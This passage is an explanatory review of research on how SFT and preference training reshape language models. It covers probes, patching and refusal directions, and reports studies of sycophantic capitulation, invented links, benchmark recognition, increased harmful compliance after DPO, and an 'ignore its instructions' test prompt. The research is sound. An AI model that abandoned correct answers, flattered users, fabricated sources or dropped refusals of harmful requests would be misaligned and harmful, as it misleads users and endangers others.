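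In the second formula, $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one. For example, if $h$ is (3, 1) and $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8), the component of $h$ along $\hat r$ is $3\times0.6 + 1\times0.8 = 2.6$. Subtracting $2.6\,\hat r$ from $h$ leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along $\hat r$.

In activation patching, the evaluator gives two checkpoints the same prompt, copies the first checkpoint's activations at a chosen layer and position into the second, and lets the second finish. If the second checkpoint's answer changes to match the first's, those activations account for the difference between the answers. Model stitching combines the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of the other.

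A probe can decode a property from the activations even if the model doesn't use that property. Activations preserve much of the information about the words in the prompt, so a probe can often detect whatever a word count could. Steering and patching are better evidence of use because they change the activations and measure the effect on the output, though they can also put the model in a state it would never reach on its own. To control for both problems, evaluators need to check that a probe trained on shuffled labels does no better than chance, and that steering with a random direction of the same size has little effect on the answers.

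### Knowledge, truth and refusal

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used these methods on base and post-trained models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To locate factual knowledge, they paired statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the true statement into the model's run on the false one, one token position and layer at a time, and measured how far its output moved towards "TRUE".

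Post-training hardly changed the resulting maps. Across seven sets of statements, the correlation between the maps for Llama's base and Instruct models ranged from 0.98 to 0.998. These figures may overstate the similarity, because Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps. Individual locations still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps also show only where a fact influences the verdict, so they can't be used to tell whether the model learned new facts.

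Patching the base model's activations into the post-trained model nearly always worked, but the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts usable and develops some new ones.

Probes for truth transferred well. Du and colleagues trained each probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth, always on the Instruct model's activations:

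| Test statements | Instruct model's own probe | Base model's probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cities and countries | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Symbols of elements | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Assorted facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's truth direction also worked for steering the Instruct model. When Du and colleagues used it to flip the Instruct model's verdicts, its effect differed by at most 0.04 from that of the Instruct model's own direction, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift.

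Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in each model by comparing its activations on harmful and harmless requests. They removed the direction from the Instruct model while it responded to 100 harmful requests, and added it for 100 harmless ones.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change to the model | 98% | 0% |
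| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model. This is less surprising because the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests and so had little refusal behaviour to extract. The direction did work in one case, when Du and colleagues added it to the SFT model and that model refused 85% of harmless requests.

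The SFT model comes from the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 recipe and the Instruct model from Meta. They share a base model and little else, so the difference between their directions could come from preference training, from differences between the two developers' data, or both.

### Answers that don't use what the model represents

A truth direction can survive post-training while the model uses it differently. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tests for this by comparing probes with the models' answers on whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The study used 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, and covered six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, including Olmo 3 7B, and their post-trained versions. For each text, Laubrock computed a graded score from the model's answer, the log-probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch"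 (human).

Laubrock reports results as $d'$ ("d-prime"), which measures how well a judge separates two classes, whatever its general leaning towards one answer:

$$d' = \sqrt2\; z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human text, and $z$ converts that chance into standard deviations of a normal distribution. An AUC of 50% gives a $d'$ of 0, 76% gives 1, and 24% gives −1. A model that calls every text human can still have a high $d'$ if it is less sure about the AI texts. A negative $d'$ means that human texts tend to get the higher AI scores, which a general bias towards answering "human" can't explain.

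Probes separated the texts well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. The $d'$ of the models' own answers was mostly near zero and sometimes far below it, as with post-trained Qwen3 8B, which scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments. A classifier that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so the probes weren't detecting anything deep, and the models failed to use differences in word frequency when they answered.

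Post-training made the answers less sensitive in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to −0.11. For a model near chance, this means ordering about ten fewer pairs in every hundred correctly. The average change was similar, at −0.29, when Laubrock included two other wordings of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three wordings. The average decline is reasonably well supported, but it doesn't reliably predict what will happen in any one model.

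Three of the model families have checkpoints from each stage, and most of their declines came during SFT:

| Model and texts | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo 2 7B, summaries | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.46 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, summaries | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, chats | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.30 |

Only Olmo 3 Instruct's decline on the chats came at the preference stage. The corpus has only 61 human messages, so each of these values has a standard error of roughly 0.15. A drop of 0.21 is weak evidence, even though both checkpoints judged the same messages. On the newspaper segments, the same model had already fallen from 0.60 to −0.28 during SFT.

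Examples in the prompt partly corrected the problem. With 16 labelled texts before each question, scores on the chats rose reliably in 8 of 11 cases, but the post-trained model still scored below its base model in all five pairs Laubrock compared. Post-training also changed how the models used information in the prompt. Laubrock raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, a change that would raise an ideal judge's log-odds by 2.77. The base models' log-odds rose by 0.18 to 1.40, while those of five of the six post-trained models rose by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of the post-trained models' increase occurred because they give more extreme probabilities in general.

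### Post-training can also repair answers

Laubrock found the opposite effect with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The models judged 748 matched pairs of one true and one false statement. Probes reached the highest $d'$ the test can record, 4.54, in every base model.

| Model | Answers, base | Answers, SFT | Answers, final | Probe, final |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
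| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 | 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.31 |

In four of the six models, the base model's answers made poor use of a truth signal that a probe could decode perfectly. Post-training largely or wholly fixed this. The Gemma figures are less certain because those base models rarely answered "True" or "False". Qwen3 and Olmo 3 didn't have this problem to begin with, and Olmo 3's answers became somewhat worse after post-training.

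Laubrock trained probes on ordinary statements and applied them to negated statements about which country a city is in. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, the probes scored false negated statements as truer than true ones ($d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43). After SFT, the probes ranked them correctly. The base models may have been judging whether the city and country belong together while ignoring the "not".

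The base models already represented the facts about geography that they needed, but an evaluator who saw only the improved answers might conclude that post-training had taught them those facts. On a set of assorted facts without negation, the base models' answers were already close to what the probes could decode, and post-training changed those answers much less. We would expect this if post-training mostly changes the readout, since the base models had little unused information left for their answers to draw on.

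### Where the change happens

To find where the authorship answers had changed, Laubrock patched activations between the base and SFT checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Apertus. Halfway through the 32 layers, copying the base model's activations for the text into Apertus's SFT checkpoint made little difference ($d'$ went from −0.04 to −0.11). Copying the activations for the question and answer cue that follow the text raised $d'$ to 0.41, almost the base model's 0.43. By that depth, the two checkpoints differed in how they used the text to answer the question, not in how they represented it.

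However, the readout explanation is too simple for the lower layers. In Apertus, the activations for the text carried part of the authorship difference up to layer 12. For negated statements in OLMo 2, Laubrock patched the SFT checkpoint's activations for the statement alone into the base model at layer 12, and this transferred 82% of the repair. SFT had changed how OLMo 2 represented a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new representation.

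Stitching also suggests that the change is more than a surface adjustment in the last few layers. Putting the first eight layers of Apertus's SFT checkpoint under the base model's remaining 24 lowered $d'$ on the summaries from 0.43 to −0.50. The hybrid did worse than either original model, so this shows that the early weights matter, but not that the whole computation happens there.

A training experiment shows how little data it takes to redirect the readout. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 authorship judgments about news articles:

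| Added judgments | Newspaper segments | Summaries | Chats |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |

Probe results on the texts hardly changed. Training on correct labels made the model's answers about chat messages worse because it applied a rule learned from news, and some features that mark AI-written news are more common in human chat messages. This experiment used SFT rather than preference training, and training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline seen in the official SFT checkpoint. A consistent signal in preference pairs could plausibly change how a model uses its representations to answer in the same way, but that needs a separate test.

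Olmo's growing tendency to give up correct answers would be a good case. An evaluator could have the SFT and DPO checkpoints read the same conversations, in which a user objects to answers that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and train a probe on the activations just before the reply to predict whether the original answer was right. The objections must have the same wording in both cases, or the probe could learn to tell them apart by the wording. If the probe does equally well on both checkpoints while the DPO checkpoint retracts more correct answers, the likely cause is a change in how the model uses the information. The evaluator can check by copying the DPO checkpoint's activations into the SFT checkpoint, separately for the objection and the original answer, to see which raises the retraction rate from 12% towards 32%.

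### Style as a direction

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the polished, regular style of post-trained models corresponds to a single direction in the model's activations. They had a base model and its post-trained version continue the same 25 texts, averaged each model's activations over the tokens it wrote, and subtracted one average from the other to get the direction. They removed this direction while the post-trained model wrote 500 new texts. They used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, to choose which layer's direction to remove.

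In 7 of 11 models, the share of texts that Pangram flagged as AI-written fell by 73 to 98 percentage points. Removing random directions from four of these models lowered the share by at most 1.6 points. The share fell much less in the Allen Institute's models, by 5.8 points from 95.6% in Olmo 3 7B Instruct and by 6.0 points from 99.0% in Tülu 3 8B.

The direction includes any average difference between the two models' activations, not just style, and part of that difference comes from the different prompt formats they received. Removing the direction made the writing plainer, but a model judge also scored it about three quarters of a point lower on five-point scales of fluency and relevance. Some of the fall in detection may therefore come from worse writing.

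Scores by training stage suggest that preference training can change how a model represents style even when the style remains obvious. In the Tülu 3 series, removing the direction lowered Pangram's detection rate by an average of 43 points after SFT but only 3 points after DPO. The style may have spread over several directions during DPO, or become so strong that removing one direction no longer hid it. In Olmo 3, removal had little effect on average at any stage, so an evaluator can't rely on this method to remove the model's style and see how much of the judged gain remains.

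### Features that seem to appear after training

Probes find only the properties that an evaluator thinks to test. Crosscoders search for differences without a list. A crosscoder learns a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and uses them to reconstruct the activations of both models:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

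Feature $j$ has the same strength $f_j$ in both sums but a separate vector $d_j$ for each model, and the $b$ terms are constants. If a feature's vector for the base model shrinks to nearly zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

Many of these apparent discoveries were false. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard method penalizes long vectors, so it can shrink a feature's base vector to zero even though the base model represents the concept. It can also attribute the concept to other features in the base model. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features found by the standard crosscoder had one or both problems.

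Minder and colleagues then used a method that keeps only the strongest features and doesn't penalize vector length, and found more features that were truly specific to the chat model. These features respond to false information, personal questions and different reasons for refusing, and several are active on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. This fits Laubrock's finding that much of the change is at the positions after the text, since the markers come between the user's text and the reply.

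Features for refusal and false information are hard to describe as formatting, so chat training evidently does more than adjust style. But these features don't show that the chat model gained knowledge. Minder and colleagues compared a base model with a finished chat model, so either SFT or preference training could have produced the features. Running a crosscoder on Olmo's SFT and DPO checkpoints would help narrow down which stage produced them. Features can also help evaluators audit the preference data.

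### What DPO does by itself

Very few of these internal comparisons isolate preference training. Laubrock and Anand and colleagues include some checkpoints from just before and after DPO, but the clearest evidence comes from models trained with DPO alone on narrow, artificial tasks.

Lee and colleagues did this early on with toxicity. They used DPO to train GPT-2 medium to prefer its ordinary continuations to toxic ones, which they generated by steering the model with their toxicity probe. The model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet its weights barely changed. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means an identical direction. The neurons that promoted toxic words remained but became less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it, and they could restore the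 toxic behaviour by reactivating those neurons.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this account on four models. They set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons in the original model to their values after DPO. If quieting these neurons explained the effect, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it did with DPO.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Four large groups changed |
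|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction. DPO had slightly shifted the activations of neurons throughout the model, about half of them away from toxicity and the rest towards it. The small net effects at each layer added up. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that shifted away from toxicity into four groups, and changing all four groups together had roughly the same effect as DPO. This result is partly due to how they selected the neurons, since they chose ones that had shifted in the right direction, but it does show that the effect was spread widely.

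Lee and colleagues' observation that the weights barely move held up in the newer models, but their explanation in terms of a few neurons did not. Despite the small weight changes, Llama's perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) roughly doubled on ordinary Wikipedia text after DPO. An evaluator therefore can't infer from nearly unchanged weights that a model's abilities are unchanged.

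In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found that DPO can also affect how confidently a model acts. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which a player tries to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash". They took the first paragraph written after the player had worked out the rule, and subtracted the average activation before the paragraph met the rule from the average afterwards. This gave a direction in Qwen3-8B that seems to track whether the model expects to succeed. Steering the model towards the high end of this direction made it backtrack less on mathematics problems and write fewer comments in its code.

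They then trained 50 copies of the model with DPO, each to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The preferred word scored highest on the axis in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The increase also appeared in ordinary sentences containing the word, where it was about 25 times as large as for words the model had not learned to prefer.

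The effect extended to programming, although the training data contained nothing about code. Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of these models to solve 225 programming problems and to use the preferred word when naming functions and variables. The models wrote shorter solutions with fewer comments, while other words made little difference. In models trained to avoid a word, using that word had the opposite effect.

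These experiments used one model and an extremely simple preference, and the axis may partly reflect the guessing game that produced it. The shift was also modest, since the preferred word scored highest in just over a third of trials. Still, the result makes it harder to separate changes in style from deeper ones. An evaluator who saw only the code would notice fewer comments and call the change stylistic, but it may come from a change in the model's confidence that could also make the model less likely to check its work.

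## Read the preference data, then test honesty, agreement and values

When developers release their preference pairs, as Olmo's did, an evaluator can compare the chosen and rejected answers and list the habits a model might learn from the differences, then test for them. The list will be incomplete, because a model can also learn a habit that isn't visible in any single pair.

### What voters reward

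*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) searched seven preference datasets for such differences without deciding in advance what to look for. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the results. Like a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder learns features of which only a few are active at once, but it doesn't compare two models. Each dataset got 32 features, with about four active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature from examples, and the researchers kept only the descriptions that correctly identified the feature in new pairs.

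Finally, they fitted a regression to people's choices, controlling for length. The table shows how much an answer's win rate changed when it had a given feature:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---:|
| LMArena votes | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena votes | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
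| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

Arena users voted against refusals, often in favour of toxic content, while annotators of HH-RLHF, an older dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, voted against answers that complied with harmful requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets gives the model conflicting signals about when to refuse.

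Three quarters of the annotators behind the sustainability result described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so it may not reflect a political preference. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A model trained on these votes could still learn to avoid the subject even when it is relevant, and no mathematics or knowledge test would detect that.

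These are only associations, but a model can learn from them regardless of why people voted as they did. The features achieved about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting votes, so they leave a good deal unexplained. The analysis also excluded questions with a single right answer, so it can't measure how much voters rewarded correctness.

Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original labels picked the safe answer 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected by chance. One trained on the reversed labels picked it 46.2% of the time, and its other scores stayed within the margin of error. A small part of a dataset can evidently determine how a reward model treats refusals, although the researchers didn't use theirs to train an assistant.

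### Predict what DPO will change

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether this kind of analysis can predict the results of training. They used Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3, but did most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. After SFT on Dolci's example answers, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on activations from one layer of the SFT model, and group the features that tend to be active together. One group might respond to refusals and another to religious texts.
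2. Run the chosen and rejected answers through the model and record which features are active in each.
3. Sort the pairs into clusters by the features active in either answer, ignoring which answer won.
4. For each pair, score a feature +1 if it is active only in the chosen answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Average the scores over each group of features.
5. Compare each cluster's average with the average for all other pairs:

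$$\Delta_{k,m} = \bar u_m(\text{pairs in cluster } k) - \bar u_m(\text{all other pairs})$$

Here $\bar u_m$ is the average score for feature group $m$. Suppose that, in a cluster of dangerous requests, 10% of pairs have refusal features active only in the chosen answer and 30% have them active only in the rejected answer. The average is −0.20. If the average elsewhere is +0.02, $\Delta$ is −0.22, and the evaluator would expect DPO to make the model refuse such requests less often. The evaluator needs to subtract the average elsewhere because chosen answers are often longer, which makes features of every kind more likely to be active in them.

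A second version of the method clusters the pairs by prompt instead, to find habits that apply only to certain kinds of question.

The researchers then trained the model with DPO, sampled answers from both checkpoints and measured how much each group of features had changed. The first method's predictions explained 90% of the variation in these changes ($R^2 = 0.9$), and the prompt-based method's explained 58%. Lower accuracy is expected for the prompt-based method because many of its clusters contain only about 0.1% of the data. That is roughly 260 pairs in a dataset the size of Olmo's, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

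The prompts for this check came from Dolci, so the high $R^2$ shows that the model learned the differences in its training data, but not that it behaves the same way on unfamiliar prompts. An evaluator still has to test each predicted behaviour separately.

### What the Dolci pairs reward

With the broad method, Bhalla and colleagues mostly found formatting, stock refusal phrases and an assistant-like tone. They also found pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request, so they ran safety tests before and after DPO on four models, including Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B. DPO made all four comply with harmful requests more often.

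The SFT checkpoints had also refused more harmless requests, including ones that only sounded dangerous. DPO on Dolci seems to have made the models less likely to refuse in general, which helps when someone asks how to kill a computer process but is dangerous when someone asks how to hurt a person. The developers may not have intended to favor compliance, because in nearly half of Olmo's pairs the label depends only on which model wrote each answer.

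The prompt-based method identified four narrower habits, and all four became more common on average when the researchers trained Llama with DPO:

- praising users who propose speculative physics, and adopting their framing without correcting it;
- writing fan fiction with questionable content;
- recognizing which benchmark a question comes from;
- giving web links, almost always invented, in answers about sensitive subjects.

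The third habit also matters for capability scores, because a model that has learned details of a test may score higher on it without becoming more capable.

Broad tests of sycophancy would have missed the physics habit. The SFT model already scored high on a suite of such tests, and DPO changed its score only slightly. Bhalla and colleagues also found few clearly sycophantic answers in the preference data outside the physics cluster.

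### Train the model without the formatting

Once an evaluator knows what the pairs reward, the next step is to train again with one of those rewards removed. Bhalla and colleagues did this for bold text, emoji, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes, which a simple text search can count. One of their most effective methods, reward shaping, changes the reward during DPO:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

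Here $s$ is a score for the unwanted feature, such as bold text, and $\lambda$ sets how much to subtract. If bold text is associated with winning, the subtraction cancels the extra reward for it. The other effective method, token filtering, excludes formatting tokens from training.

Both methods brought formatting close to its rate in the SFT model, generally without lowering accuracy on Olmo's benchmark suite. The results varied with the classifier used to detect the formatting. Targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others, because many of the classifiers responded to decorated text in general.

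So a model can go through preference training without picking up much of the extra formatting, and its benchmark accuracy doesn't seem to depend on that formatting. This is good evidence that style and capability are partly separable. But the comparison measured accuracy, not win rates, so it doesn't show how much of the judged gain comes from formatting. An evaluator could measure that by having judges compare the SFT checkpoint, the ordinary DPO checkpoint and one trained without the formatting reward. This would avoid the unintended changes that come with rewriting finished answers, though the altered training might have side effects.

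The narrower habits were harder to remove. The researchers' best method made all four less common on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable. DPO still made the questionable fan fiction more common after they filtered out the matching fan-fiction pairs. They found a much larger cluster of similar examples in Olmo's SFT data, so SFT had probably taught the habit and other preference pairs had strengthened it.

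### Giving in to objections

Reading the preference pairs would not have revealed why Olmo gives up correct answers more often after DPO. Blank and colleagues searched the pairs for examples of this behaviour and found none. Only 4% of the pairs are multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. In those 11, both answers carry out a reasonable request, and the chosen one does it better.

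A more general preference for agreement doesn't explain it either. A model judge found that 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with the user's stance. If anything, the pairs reward correcting the user, since when exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

The researchers traced the behaviour to the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen answers in the delta-learning pairs, gives up a correct answer 13.6% of the time when a user objects. Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, does so 0.6% of the time. DPO pushes a model towards whatever makes the first writer's text more probable than the second's, and this may include tendencies that none of the texts show. The reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' probabilities for an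 answer. Blank and colleagues approximate its effect on this behaviour with

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the writers of the chosen and rejected answers give in. For the two Qwen models this is $\ln(13.6/0.6) = 3.1$.

To test the idea, they had different pairs of models answer the same prompts and trained Olmo's SFT checkpoint on each new dataset. That checkpoint gives in 12.5% of the time. Some of the results were:

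| Writer of chosen answers | Writer of rejected answers | Chosen writer gives in | Rejected writer gives in | Olmo gives in after DPO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 0.6B | 5.3% | 0.6% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 26.3% | 24.2% | 21.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
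| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |

Across the trained models, the log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in how often they gave in. In the second row, training on Qwen3 14B's answers nearly tripled Olmo's rate, even though Qwen3 14B gives in less often than Olmo's SFT checkpoint did, so Olmo can't have simply copied it. As with the section headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment, the trained model went well past both models that wrote the answers.

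The ratio doesn't fully explain the results. The two Llama models give in almost equally often, but training on their answers raised Olmo's rate to 21.9%. In four of the seven rows, the more sycophantic writer is also the larger model, so a general difference in quality could account for part of the effect. In the other three, the more sycophantic writer is the smaller model, and the results are mixed. Olmo's rate rose when OLMo 2 7B wrote the chosen answers and OLMo 2 32B wrote the rejected ones, but barely changed when the two swapped roles. The rate fell when Qwen3 4B wrote the chosen answers, although that model gives in slightly more often than Qwen3 14B. Each pairing has only one trained model, so these results are inconclusive.

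The contrast between chosen and rejected answers matters more than the chosen answers alone. SFT on only the chosen answers raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half of the rise in the released DPO checkpoint, which reached 31.6%. Six other training methods that use both chosen and rejected answers gave rates between 32% and 45%.

No small group of pairs seems responsible. Removing as many as 60,000 of the pairs that best matched the change in Olmo's behaviour, as identified by a probe, didn't reduce the rate. When the model was trained on random subsets of the delta-learning pairs, the rate rose gradually, from 14.3% with 10,000 pairs to 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by deleting a few bad examples, and would have to change which models write the answers.

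Preference training doesn't always have this effect. In Tülu 3, DPO on GPT-judged pairs of answers from many different models lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues retrained the same SFT checkpoint on pairs written by the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%. For Olmo, the GPT-judged pairs alone gave 21.1% and the delta-learning pairs alone 38.1%. The delta-learning method that brought Olmo's gains in mathematics also seems to have made the model easier to talk out of a correct answer.

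### Why accuracy scores miss this

MMLU scores only the first answer to each question, with no second turn in which a user could object. When Blank and colleagues required short answers, Olmo scored 56.3% on the full test after SFT and 57.5% after DPO. Among all their checkpoints scoring between 56% and 58%, the share of correct answers abandoned under pressure ranged from 5% to 44%.

How the user objects also matters a great deal. In the main test's eleven objections, the user tells the model that it is wrong or asks whether it is sure, without suggesting another answer. When the user named a particular wrong option, the SFT checkpoint gave in 97.5% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 96.7%. The model therefore already gave in to specific objections almost every time before DPO, and DPO extended this weakness to vaguer ones.

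The test also can't distinguish a model that keeps its correct answers from one that never changes any answer. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered the rate to 0.6%, but the resulting model may well fail to correct real mistakes. It also scored 39.3% on MMLU, compared with 57.7% for the model trained on the original labels, partly because a fifth of its answers contained no readable choice.

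An evaluator should therefore include questions that the model first gets wrong, and report how often it corrects those answers and how often it abandons right ones. If both rates rise after DPO, the model changes its answers more readily, which may be sensible when users object mainly to mistakes. If only the rate of abandoning right answers rises, the model has become less reliable.

### Stances on contested topics

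Opinion questions have no correct answers, so accuracy scores are even less useful for measuring a model's values. Bhatia and colleagues measured values by asking 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. The model answered every question five times at each checkpoint, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

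Most of the change came from SFT, and the direction depended on the training data. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, made a Llama model more neutral on immigration. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised the model's support for immigration by 0.15, though neither dataset was meant to teach political opinions.

The paper concludes that preference training on standard data brings "minimal to no value drift", but its table is less clear-cut. These are the changes in probability after training on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. SimPO is a method similar to DPO that doesn't use a reference model.

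| Topic and method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Immigration, PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Immigration, SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Climate change, PPO | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Climate change, DPO | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Climate change, SimPO | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

SimPO moved roughly a quarter of the probability on climate questions from neutral to support, a larger shift than the rise in support on immigration that SFT on Alpaca produced. DPO's changes were smaller and went towards opposition. No method moved any stance on abortion by more than 0.13. Overall, standard preference training usually changes stances less than SFT does, but it can still change some of them noticeably.

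Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to standard datasets, in which the chosen and rejected answers mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or wording. Similarly, Movva and colleagues point out that people can only express a preference about features that differ between the two answers. In PRISM, 21 models supplied the answers, which differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately different values, and these differed much more in content.

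To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the chosen answers supported immigration, they measured a drift towards support of 0.53 with DPO, 0.15 with SimPO and none with PPO. When the chosen answers opposed it, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Preference training can therefore change values when the pairs contrast them. SimPO had increased support more than DPO on standard data, but DPO increased it more on these pairs, so an evaluator can't infer one method's effect from another's.

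Liu and colleagues studied what happens when the opinions in the training data are unbalanced. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually give different answers. They then trained models on data that favoured one group's answers to varying degrees. The measure was the share of answers matching the first group, among those matching either:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

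If 70% of the training examples match the first group and the agreement score is above 0.7, training has amplified the imbalance. This happened after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with GRPO, on questions the training data covered. The SFT data used before DPO was balanced, so the preference stage itself caused the amplification in that case. The amplification was weakest in the sequences that ended with GRPO, and when the models reasoned in writing before answering, their answers roughly matched the proportions in the data.

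Two models with the same agreement score can also differ in how easily their preference can be changed. The researchers partly reversed the final stage of training by scaling down the change it had made to the weights. Among models trained in two stages, those whose party preference had switched in the second stage switched back on about half of the questions (48% to 59%), while those that had kept the same preference throughout switched on at most 1%. The earlier preference was evidently still in the weights. In other tests, a prompt told the model to ignore its instructions and pick the other party's answer. Models that had been neutral after both stages complied 58% of the time, compared with 2% or 14%, depending on the party, for models with a consistent preference.

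Scores on eight capability benchmarks didn't change systematically with the mixture of opinions. Values can also spread through capability training. Liu and colleagues used SFT to train small models on a larger model's answers to mathematics, knowledge or common-sense questions, and the small models took on some of its political leaning. The training data contained no opinion questions, much as Olmo's preference pairs contained no examples of giving in.

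### Warmth, errors and character

Training a model to be friendlier may change the facts it gives as well as its style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, using SFT rather than preference training. They had the assistant's replies in 1,617 real conversations rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the result.

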